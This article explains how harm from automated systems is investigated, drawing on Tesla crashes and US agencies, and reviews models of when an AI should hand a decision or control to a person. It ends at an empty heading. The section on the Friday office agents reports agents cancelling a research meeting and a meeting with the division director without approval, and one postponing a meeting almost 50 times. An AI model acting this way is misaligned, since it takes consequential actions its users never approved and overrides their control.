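# Investigating Harm from AI Systems and Deciding When a Human Should Take Control

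## Incidents, investigations and handovers: the basic ideas

A car is driving itself along a motorway while the person behind the wheel reads a message. The car reaches roadworks its software cannot interpret, and a chime signals the person to take over. The person looks up, spends a few seconds making sense of the cones, and grabs the wheel just after the car hits a barrier.

After such a crash, investigators need to find out why the software failed at the roadworks and whether anyone could reasonably have expected the driver to prevent the crash. The same questions come up when an autopilot disconnects in bad weather, when a diagnostic program passes a doubtful scan to a doctor, or when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) damages a company's data. Most of the evidence comes from road vehicles, because investigators have examined them most thoroughly.

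An *incident* is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or came close to it. It is an *accident* if it caused injury or damage, and a *near miss* if it did not. Near misses are worth studying because they can involve the same failures as accidents. If the driver had steered past the barrier with a metre to spare, the software fault and the slow reaction would have been the same. Legal usage varies, and in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014) for one set of US accident rules, the word "accident" covers incidents too.

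A *handover* is the transfer of control, or of a decision, from an automated system to a person. The chime was a *takeover request*. The *time budget* is the time between that request and the moment the system can no longer handle the situation. The *takeover time* is how long the person takes after the request to make a first deliberate control input. At the roadworks, the takeover time was longer than the time budget. A shorter takeover time would not have guaranteed a good outcome, because the first input can be wrong and steering round an obstacle also takes time.

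### Three inquiries into one event

One crash can lead to a safety investigation, a regulator's defect investigation and a court case, and people often confuse them. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Three days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle rules and can seek recalls, announced that it was looking into the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Within the week, the woman's family had sued both Tesla and the driver, according to Stan's *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates and recommends but cannot make rules, issued a preliminary report in July. According to ABC13's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds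 of more than 70 mph* (2026), the driver had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. By that account, the driver overrode the software without being prompted, so the crash was not a failed handover. The agencies could investigate at the same time because, under the U.S. Code, the NTSB's authority does not prevent other agencies from investigating the same accident.

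A *safety investigation* tries to prevent a recurrence and does not assign legal blame. Under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, inquiries by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) are fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties". The Board is independent of the Department of Transportation. Its five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, vote on the cause of the accident (NTSB, 2024). Investigations usually take 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. It gives the annual caseload as about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents but only about 60 accidents in rail, road, sea and pipeline transport combined, so the Board investigates very few car crashes.

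The Board has strong powers to gather evidence. It can subpoena witnesses under the U.S. Code's *Administrative* provisions, and its staff can enter an accident site and inspect any related record. Since a May 2024 amendment to the Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section, the Board can also require a manufacturer or its suppliers to hand over recorded data, any information the Board needs to interpret that data, and design specifications the Board can use in its own simulations. For automated vehicles, the information for interpreting data may matter most, because an outsider can do little with a log in a private format.

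Manufacturers also take part directly, as "parties" that lend technical experts. According to a presentation hosted by the National Academies, plaintiffs, attorneys and insurers may not be parties, and the Board does its analysis without the parties present. Families have objected that company engineers can take the wreckage apart while the families' lawyers are excluded. US courts have upheld the arrangement, according to the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*, because the Board's task is to find the probable cause, not to settle liability. The investigation produces a report and a set of recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to the department, but may refuse it if the response gives reasons.

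In a *defect investigation*, investigators assess whether a type of vehicle or component poses an unreasonable risk, and they treat a single crash as one piece of evidence. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes the process. Staff screen more than 6,000 consumer complaints a month, along with manufacturers' own reports of deaths, injuries and failures. If a pattern looks serious, they open a preliminary evaluation and send the manufacturer a letter requesting technical documents and records of similar incidents. They may then begin an engineering analysis, which includes laboratory tests and letters to rival manufacturers for comparison. After that, they may send a letter requesting a recall. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the preliminary evaluation and 18 months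 for the engineering analysis. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and records* section, the agency can demand records and inspect vehicles and premises. It can also order a recall, though manufacturers usually file one before it does.

The NHTSA inquiry at Katy was a *special crash investigation*, a close engineering study of one crash that adds to a research data set. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 of these since 2016 for Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, but that number is not a count of suspected defects. Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, by contrast, resulted from a defect investigation. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), NHTSA found that the design of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, and Tesla responded with a software update that added alerts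 and checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update worked.

A *court case* settles who owes what to whom. Each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, under a judge's supervision, and the case produces a verdict or a settlement. *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a typical result. In 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was bending down to look for a dropped phone when his Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people beside it. Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla. A percentage of responsibility is useful for dividing damages, but not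 much use to an engineer. Many suits also end without a finding. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reported that Tesla settled a suit over a fatal collision with a parked fire truck before any jury heard it.

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars any part of a Board accident report from being used as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a judge striking both the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. Lawyers can still get the underlying factual records through freedom-of-information requests. Companies therefore have somewhat less reason to fear being candid with the Board than they would if juries could see its findings.

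### Looking past the last human error

*Probable cause* is an investigating board's formal statement of what caused an accident. Boards usually also list *contributing factors*, conditions that made the accident more likely or more severe. For the roadworks crash, a board could write that the probable cause was the driver's late response. That would be accurate, but it wouldn't prevent another crash, because other drivers will also be reading when the chime sounds. A more useful report would add things that somebody can change: the chime came four seconds before the barrier, the manufacturer let the feature run on roads with construction work, and nobody had shown the driver what a takeover request looked like.

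Kahn and colleagues sort such factors by whether they lie with the user, in the technical design, or in the organisation that deploys the system. They study *overreliance* (they use the psychologists' term, automation bias), which means trusting an automated system beyond what it can do and so failing to watch or correct it. In their starkest example, which involves no AI, faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office showed money missing from branches. The organisation trusted the software over the people, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Kahn and colleagues also warn against blaming the software alone when an automated car crashes, since the cause often lies in the combination of a system and the way someone used it.

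*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) divides failures of human oversight into five classes: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. It places "insufficient reaction time" and "delayed notification" under workflow rather than the human. On that reading, when a driver takes the wheel too late, the fault lies largely in how the handover was designed. The paper also uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose main function turns out to be absorbing the blame so that a faulty system can stay in service.

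### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

How much an investigator can fairly expect of a driver depends on the level of automation. The engineering society SAE defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and three matter here.

| SAE level | Who must watch the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2, *partial automation* | The driver, throughout | The driver, with or without a warning |
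| 3, *conditional automation* | The system | The driver, after a takeover request |
| 4, driverless within set conditions | The system | The system itself |

At Level 2 the person is legally and practically driving, in SAE's words "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The system may give no takeover request, because the driver is expected to have noticed the problem already. Many Level 2 cars have *driver monitoring*, which uses sensors and software to assess whether the driver is paying attention. The car in the roadworks example was at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to read a message and safety depends on the takeover request. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need anyone on board to take over, though it may receive *remote assistance*, which is advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer.

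### Bainbridge's argument

Levels 2 and 3 both keep a person ready to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case against relying on that person. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, with examples from the cockpit.

She argues that designers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over needs manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After months of watching, an experienced operator becomes an inexperienced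 one. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need more skill than average at a time when they have less.

Knowledge of the current situation has the same problem. Operators of manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has just been called in by an alarm lacks that understanding and must decide on very little information.

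People also cannot be relied on to watch an automated system closely enough to catch its mistakes. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened on it. An alarm can do the watching, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And when a computer has the job because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, was busy with emails and calls when he tested Autopilot in 2016, and he later wrote in an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

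The most reliable systems, which almost never need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training that person. Bainbridge suggests regular spells of manual control or practice on a simulator, but concedes that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. She acknowledges that automation can also improve performance, citing a study in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Her paper is an argument based on studies of trained operators. Experiments are needed to establish how far it applies to ordinary drivers, who get no simulator practice and often no training, though it would be surprising if they coped better.

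### What a failing system can do

A system that reaches its limits can carry on, warn a human, hand over control, or make a *safe stop*, such as braking to a halt by itself. Engineers call the state after a safe stop a minimal risk condition.

Carrying on after a fault is sometimes right, for instance when a minor sensor fails and the alternative is halting in a tunnel. But Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller may keep compensating for a growing fault, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. She therefore argues that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A warning alerts the person while leaving the system running, and NHTSA's screening method gives some idea of how much this helps. In its sample risk matrix, a failure that can kill reaches the top risk band at the second of five frequency levels if the driver gets no noticeable sign of it, but only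 at the fourth if there is one.

Bainbridge bases the choice between handing over and stopping on the time available and the cost of a shutdown. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop automatically. Where the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down. If the failure is somewhat faster, the operator can use a few drilled responses to gain time, provided they practise them often. If it unfolds within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her example of a system that cannot simply shut down is an aircraft in flight. A car usually can, but a car stationary in a fast lane is also dangerous, and mathematical models therefore compare the options by expected loss, which is the loss from each outcome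 weighted by its probability.

### Handing over control and asking for a decision

In the roadworks case, the person had to start steering immediately, at speed. Suppose instead that a driverless car has already stopped in front of the cones and sends a remote assistant a request to cross the solid line to get round them. The assistant needs good information and sound judgement but no steering skill, and the car can stay stopped while they decide. This is a handover of a decision, whereas the earlier case was a handover of control. Evidence about one kind of handover does not automatically apply to the other.

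Chiodo and colleagues analyse the ways a program can consult a person using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if the answer can change which results remain possible. Trivial monitoring involves no real question, and the person can only let the program run or stop it. An endpoint action involves exactly one real question, and the person's answer is the result. An involved interaction has repeated real questions, with computation in between. For example, a route planner could offer one route to accept or reject, list several to choose from, or work out the trip with the driver step by step. Some of these differences matter to a person even though they are only formal in mathematics. For instance,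 20 yes-or-no questions carry the same information as one choice from a list of 1,048,576 routes.

They expect stop-or-proceed arrangements to be especially prone to overreliance, fatigue and lack of nerve, because the person has little to do until the system must be stopped. Their model also assumes that the oracle answers instantly. That assumption does little harm when the decision is whether to approve a loan, but for a car approaching a barrier it leaves out the time budget.

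## Mathematical models of when to hand over control

A useful model of handover needs a penalty for waiting, which the oracle machine lacks. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) built a model with such a penalty after office software they used every day failed because it lacked one. They wrote about meetings, but the same calculation applies to cars.

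### The office assistants behind the model

In 2000 their group at the University of Southern California gave each member a software agent called Friday. It tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and proposed its user as a speaker. Its hardest task was judging whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better, but constant questions would have been annoying, and a user walking across campus might not see them.

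The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, along with the action its user preferred, and used them to build two decision trees (chains of simple tests fitted to past cases). One tree chose an action, and the other chose whether to ask the user first. When Friday asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while everyone else sat in the meeting room. The group then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. This helped, but Friday still made some serious mistakes in round-the-clock use. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit had run out and it had to act without an answer. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because it correctly applied a rule it had learned but didn't account for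 the annoyance this caused.

Earlier systems, such as Eric Horvitz's 1999 calendar assistant LookOut, had compared the expected benefit of acting with the expected benefit of asking. Horvitz assumed that a user at a workstation would answer promptly, but Scerri and colleagues did not.

### The expected-utility formula

Their model gives each plan an expected utility, which is the average benefit over everything that might happen, weighted by probability:

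$$EU = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,[\,Q(t) - W(t)\,]\,dt$$

Here *t* is the time since the agent began trying to get a decision. *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision made at time *t* by whoever has control. It combines the chance that the decision is right with the benefit of a right decision and the harm of a wrong one, so a person who rarely errs can still have a low *Q*(*t*) if the errors are disastrous. *W*(*t*) is the loss that has built up by time *t* because nobody has decided. It rises until a deadline and then stays level because further delay does no more harm, as when a meeting has already collapsed. *p*(*t*) is the probability density of the response time, so the area under its curve between two times is the probability of a response between them. The integral adds up the net benefit of a response at each moment, weighted by how likely the response is to come then.

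Suppose the agent asks a person and takes control back at time *T* if no answer has come. The formula then splits in two:

$$EU = \int_0^T p(t)\,[\,Q_H(t) - W(t)\,]\,dt \;+\; [\,1 - R(T)\,]\,[\,Q_A(T) - W(T)\,]$$

The subscripts *H* and *A* stand for the human and the agent, and *R*(*T*) is the probability that the human has answered by time *T*. The first part covers cases where the human answers in time. In the remaining cases, the agent makes its own, usually worse, decision after already incurring the penalty for waiting.

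The agent can also buy time, for instance by postponing the meeting. This has a fixed price, because it disrupts other people's schedules, but it sets the waiting clock back. If Friday postpones a three o'clock meeting by 15 minutes at three o'clock, the cost of indecision goes back to building up as slowly as it did at a quarter to three. In symbols, if the agent buys *D* minutes at time *s* for a price *C*, the total cost of deciding at a later time *t* is

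$$W(s) + [\,W(t-D) - W(s-D)\,] + C$$

The agent still pays for the waiting it did before time *s*. Buying time only makes later waiting cheaper.

### Why a plan can have several steps

With these pieces, the agent can plan a sequence of actions. For example, it may ask the user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting, wait again and finally decide for itself. Because the agent can take control back, it can reasonably ask somebody who is very capable but often unavailable, which would otherwise be risky.

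Scerri and colleagues proved some conditions under which an agent that has asked a person for a decision should take back control or arrange more time. Taking back control is worthwhile if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over the agent's. If waiting costs do not accelerate and the person is equally likely to answer in any given minute, the agent should keep waiting regardless of the costs so far, because the tradeoff stays the same. Arranging more time is worthwhile only if it reduces waiting costs by more than the cost of arranging it. It helps most when the chance of a response is moderate, since a person who is about to answer does not need the extra time and a person who is unlikely to answer will probably not use it. The best number of postponements depends on the situation.

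The calculated values for Friday show how much the sequence matters. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and then waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking but later taking control back scored 41.9. Adding a postponement raised the score only to 42.05. For a large meeting at which an absent user had only a passive role, asking first scored 14.6, the same as deciding alone, mainly because users took about an hour to answer a message on a handheld device, compared with about five minutes at their workstation.

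The team also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and searched for the best plan for each group. In 70% of cases, the best plan included more than one transfer of control. When waiting did almost no harm, the best plan was usually to give control to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, the agent did best to give that decision-maker a brief chance to respond and then act itself. Longer plans were useful mostly between these two extremes.

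### What happened in the office

The group replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process. This standard method lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability and value of each outcome, then computes the best action for every situation. Friday's version had 2,800 situations for each meeting. It set an infinite penalty on postponing a meeting a fourth time, which ruled out another run of 50 postponements.

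Ten people used the agents between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without help. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the earlier disasters. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes sooner than necessary. Users could also set fixed rules, and some barred Friday from moving meetings into their lunch hour.

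This evidence is encouraging, but the researchers tested the system on themselves without a comparison group, and they say they could not establish whether its decisions were the best possible. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

As the researchers increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked its user more often and then less often. When the penalty was low, it could decide for itself at little risk. When the penalty was very high, waiting for an answer was too risky, so Friday decided for itself even though its decision was poor. High stakes therefore justify asking a person only if that person can answer before the delay does the damage, which is directly relevant to vehicles.

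### A handover on the road, with numbers

Suppose a Level 3 car detects roadworks it cannot interpret. All the figures are invented, and a crash counts as a loss of 100 units. If the car carries on, it has a 10% chance of crashing, so the expected loss is 10. If it makes a safe stop, the expected loss is 3, which covers the disruption and the small chance that another vehicle runs into it. If it issues a takeover request and the driver responds in time, the chance of a crash is 2% and the expected loss is 2. If the driver does not respond, nobody is controlling the car, so the chance of a crash is 50% and the expected loss is 50.

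With four seconds' notice, 60% of drivers respond in time. With ten seconds, 95% do.

| What the car does | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 0.10 × 100 | 10 |
| Stops at once | fixed cost | 3 |
| Hands over with 4 seconds' notice | 0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × 50 | 21.2 |
| Hands over with 10 seconds' notice | 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 50 | 4.4 |
| Hands over with 10 seconds' notice, but stops if nobody responds | 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 | 2.05 |

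The four-second handover is more than twice as dangerous as carrying on despite the problem. A ten-second handover is much better than carrying on but still worse than stopping at once, because more than half of the remaining loss comes from the 5% of drivers who do not respond.

It is easy to work out how reliable drivers would have to be. If *r* is the proportion who respond in time, the expected loss of a handover without a fallback is

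$$2r + 50(1-r) = 50 - 48r$$

Setting this equal to 3, the loss from stopping, gives *r* = 47/48, or about 98%. The average takeover time is therefore a poor guide to whether such a handover is safe. A designer also needs the distribution of takeover times measured in experiments, which shows how slow the slowest drivers are.

With a fallback that stops the car whenever nobody responds, the expected loss from a handover is 2*r* + 3(1 − *r*), where *r* is the response rate. This is below 3, the loss from stopping, for any response rate above zero. Even the four-second handover has an expected loss of only 2.4. The decision now depends on how well people drive once they have responded. If hurried drivers crash 10% of the time instead of 2%, the expected loss from the four-second handover with a fallback is 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 3, or 7.2, and the car should stop instead. When the drivers' own expected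 loss is higher than the loss from stopping, handing over is never better than stopping, whatever the response rate.

The calculation so far assumes that waiting adds no loss, which is rarely true at motorway speed. If the ten-second wait adds an expected loss of 0.95, equivalent to a crash risk of just under 1% during the wait, it no longer has any advantage over stopping at once. Waiting can also make the fallback more dangerous, because a car that stops ten seconds later may have to brake hard beside the barrier instead of pulling over before it. If 95% of drivers respond, waiting remains the better choice until the loss from a late stop exceeds 22. If 60% respond, the limit is only 4.5. A car that gives short notice therefore needs a fallback that is nearly as safe after the wait as before it.

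The result also depends on where the vehicle is. In a fast lane with no shoulder, stopping might carry a loss of 12, which would make even carrying on better than stopping. The ten-second handover, with a loss of 4.4, would be better than both, and a loss of 2.5 would be achievable with the stop as a last resort.

### Passing a case to an expert

When a diagnostic program passes a doubtful scan to a doctor, time pressure is usually much weaker, and the main question is who is more likely to be right. Machine-learning researchers began with the *reject option*, which lets a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) decline to answer. Chow worked out the optimal rule in 1970. Let the penalty be 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for a refusal. If the classifier assigns its top answer a probability *q* of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *q*,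 so it should refuse when 1 − *q* is greater than *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule to a choice between positive and negative with *c* = 0.2. The program answers "positive" if the probability of a positive case is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines. Estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 produce the same answer because both are above the upper threshold. With two categories, *c* must also be below 0.5, since otherwise a coin toss would carry no greater expected penalty than declining.

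Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, even though someone else must then decide the case and may do so well or badly. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the loss the next decision-maker would incur on the case, and called the result *learning to defer*. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the person's loss is always the same. Their example is a program that screens for melanoma and is bad at recognising the rare kind without pigment. Under the reject option, it would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer even when its confidence is low. Conversely, it should refer some cases about which it is fairly confident, if the doctor knows that illness well.

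Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule in its general form. The program defers when its own expected error exceeds the expert's, and a cost of asking can be added to the expert's side:

$$1 - q(x) \;>\; e(x) + c(x)$$

For a particular case *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the program's best answer is right, *e*(*x*) is the probability that the expert is wrong, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of asking the expert. Suppose a program reading a scan has an 80% chance of being right, and asking a doctor costs 0.05. If the doctor errs on 10% of such cases, the program should hand over the scan, because its 0.20 chance of error is more than the doctor's 0.10 plus the 0.05 cost of asking. If the doctor errs on 30%, the program should keep the scan.

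Mozannar and Sontag show that training the best possible classifier and then adding this rule can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. They imagine two groups of patients and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. A classifier that can only draw a straight line between categories does badly if it is trained to fit both groups. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can learn the smaller group properly and leave the larger one to the expert. The classifier may then do worse when tested alone, even though the program and the expert do better together, so an investigator who tests the program without its expert would get a misleading result.

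These rules suit cases where a system hands a decision to an expert. They compare error rates and usually assume that the expert will answer. Scerri and colleagues account for late or missing answers, but their meeting software treats any answer a user gives as correct. A model of a driver taking over at speed has to account for both delay and error, since the driver may respond too late or may respond in time but steer the wrong way.

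### When the person may override without being asked

A driver can grab the wheel before any takeover request. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this possibility in a theorem about when control should change hands. In the model, a person and an automated controller share one goal, only one has control at a time, and the person has the higher authority. If the person tries to take over when the machine has not asked, control passes with probability *p*, which Banik and Hovakimyan call the override propensity. It represents everything that makes people more or less likely to step in, such as trust, tiredness and workload.

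The full theorem covers systems with linear dynamics and costs that grow with the square of the distance from the target, but its simplest form needs only a few numbers. Let *G* be how much lower the future cost is with the person in control than with the machine in control. Let *h* be the person's cost of taking over, mostly in attention, and *a* the machine's cost of requesting this. Compared with leaving things as they are, an attempted override changes the expected cost by *h* − *pG*, where *p* is the probability that the override succeeds, because the person incurs *h* either way. A handover both agree to changes it by *h* + *a* − *G*. The best choice is the one with the lowest expected cost.

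An override is therefore better than doing nothing once *G* exceeds *h*/*p*. An agreed handover is better than an override once *G* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*). Between those two points the person should step in without waiting for a request. That range exists only if

$$p \;\geq\; \frac{h}{h+a}$$

In the paper's test, *h* was 0.3 and *a* was 0.2, so the propensity threshold was 0.6. A person with a propensity of 0.7 should override when the gap *G* is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and the machine should request a handover when the gap is larger. A person with a propensity of 0.3 is too unlikely to intervene unprompted, so the machine has to make the request. The costs in the paper imply that it should do so when *G* exceeds *h* + *a*, which is 0.5. The theorem as printed uses *a*/(1 − *p*) here too, which would trigger the handover at about 0.29, when its cost would still exceed its benefit.

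Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* from how often an operator has intervened. If *p* falls below the threshold, designers should alert the operator or make intervention easier. If *p* is always well above the threshold, the operator may be intervening too often. This is sensible advice, though an alert may well change *p* itself.

They tested the method in 1,000 simulated runs of a drone descending to a target height over three seconds. Their switching rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human was always in control and 45.6 when the automation was. A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the drone was too far from its target, did worst at 55.3. They attribute this to unnecessary switching, but bad timing seems more likely, since the simpler rule switched an average of 0.92 times per run and theirs switched 1.8 times.

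The test used a second controller with different settings in place of a human. The researchers chose its override propensity and gave their rule the exact values. The theorem also assumes that the person is trying to minimise the same cost as the machine. A high propensity to override helps only when the person controls the system better than the machine does. In the Katy crash, the driver overrode the software by flooring the accelerator.

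### Whether the system knows it is failing

All these rules start with an estimate of the machine's own risk. In the roadworks example, the car stops or hands over because it estimates its crash risk at 10%. If it mistakenly estimates the risk at 1%, the expected loss from carrying on appears to be 1, less than that from a safe stop, so the car never requests a takeover. This problem has occurred in practice, when Tesla's software failed to detect that its cameras had lost visibility.

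Suppose the car detects the danger in 80% of such cases and uses the ten-second handover with a fallback, but misses it in the other 20% and carries on. The average loss is 0.80 × 2.05 + 0.20 × 10, or 3.64, and more than half of it comes from the missed cases. Getting every driver to respond would reduce the average loss by only 0.04. Raising detection from 80% to 90% would reduce it by about 0.8, some 20 times as much. The ratio depends on invented figures, but investigators should check whether a request was due before they study how the driver reacted to it.

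A confidence score is a weak safeguard against unfamiliar inputs. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish refusing a case for ambiguity from refusing it for novelty. An ambiguous case lies where the categories overlap or where the program has learned the wrong boundary between them. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. Many common classifiers learn only to tell the categories apart, so they cannot recognise an input that belongs to none of them. A program trained on cats and dogs can label a traffic cone a dog with high confidence. Detecting novelty generally requires a model of the training data, often a separate one that filters inputs before they reach the classifier. Testing such a filter needs examples of the unfamiliar situations it is supposed to catch, and developers cannot list all of those in advance.

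Even for familiar cases, Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals only if the probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each category when the probabilities contain estimation errors. Separate thresholds gave better results on remote-sensing images of land, where the program's errors differed from one category to another. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend setting thresholds from measured error rates when the scores are only estimates. Both methods need representative data, and serious failures are usually too rare to provide much of it.

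### Whether it knows the person

The estimate of the person's accuracy can be just as wrong. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most deferral systems treat an expert's accuracy as fixed. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% by late morning. A program with a 20% error rate on healthy cases should defer to those radiologists at the start of the day but handle the cases itself a few hours later. Even in the simple task of labelling small pictures, Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session.

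Mou and colleagues give the deferral rule a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right, so they don't have to assume the shape of the fatigue curve. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) does assume a curve, and during training makes the simulated expert err more often as fatigue sets in. Mou and colleagues' method beat ordinary deferral in tests on pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in these tests were also simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real people.

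The running record is also incomplete, because the system can update the expert's accuracy only when it defers a case and someone establishes the right answer. Between deferrals the record stays the same, so if the system stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, the record may not reflect any improvement after a lunch break. Cars provide even less data, because a driver might get only one real takeover request in months. As Bainbridge warned, the reliability that makes these requests rare also gives the driver less practice.

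Availability is a further problem. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing among several experts, lists limited availability and changes in expert behaviour as outside its analysis. Scerri and colleagues had already acknowledged that their model considers one decision at a time. A user who gets many requests at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly, and remote helpers for driverless cars can face similar queues. The response rate then depends partly on how often the machines send requests, so a designer cannot measure it with a single request and treat it as fixed.

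*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the office problem, in which an AI assistant has access to a user's calendar and email. The assistant may move a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting without approval. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues propose transfer-of-control strategies for such agents, extended to cover permissions, whether an action can be undone, and uncertainty about what the agent's tools will do. They also warn that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. In the formula, that person has a low *Q*, however quickly they click "approve".

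## Experiments on how quickly and how well people take over

The models above depend on how likely people are to respond within a given time and how well they respond. Researchers have measured both for drivers, nearly always in simulators and mostly since 2015.

### The standard experiment

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a typical experiment. Each of 57 people aged 18 to 72 sat in a fixed simulator with three screens at Delft University of Technology while the simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. During the drive, they did an n-back task, which psychologists use to load working memory. They watched a blue box that kept changing position and pressed a button whenever it was back where it had been one step earlier in one version of the task, or two steps earlier in another.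 A third version, with n set to zero, made almost no demand on memory.

Between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, when the car was seven seconds from a crash blocking its lane, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The participant had to drop the task, steer into the left lane, pass the crash and pull back in. Each participant did this nine times, once for each combination of three tasks and three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre). The order varied between participants so that practice would not favour any one condition.

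The simulator recorded the takeover time, the hardest braking, the sharpest steering and the lowest *time to collision*, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. After each drive, participants rated their performance and how worried they had been about an accident. They also said how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked.

Other experiments use the same structure with different details. *When Context Dominates* (2026) used two hazards, an unexpected pedestrian and a crash, and gave participants an auditory memory task during some of the drives.

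### When a takeover begins

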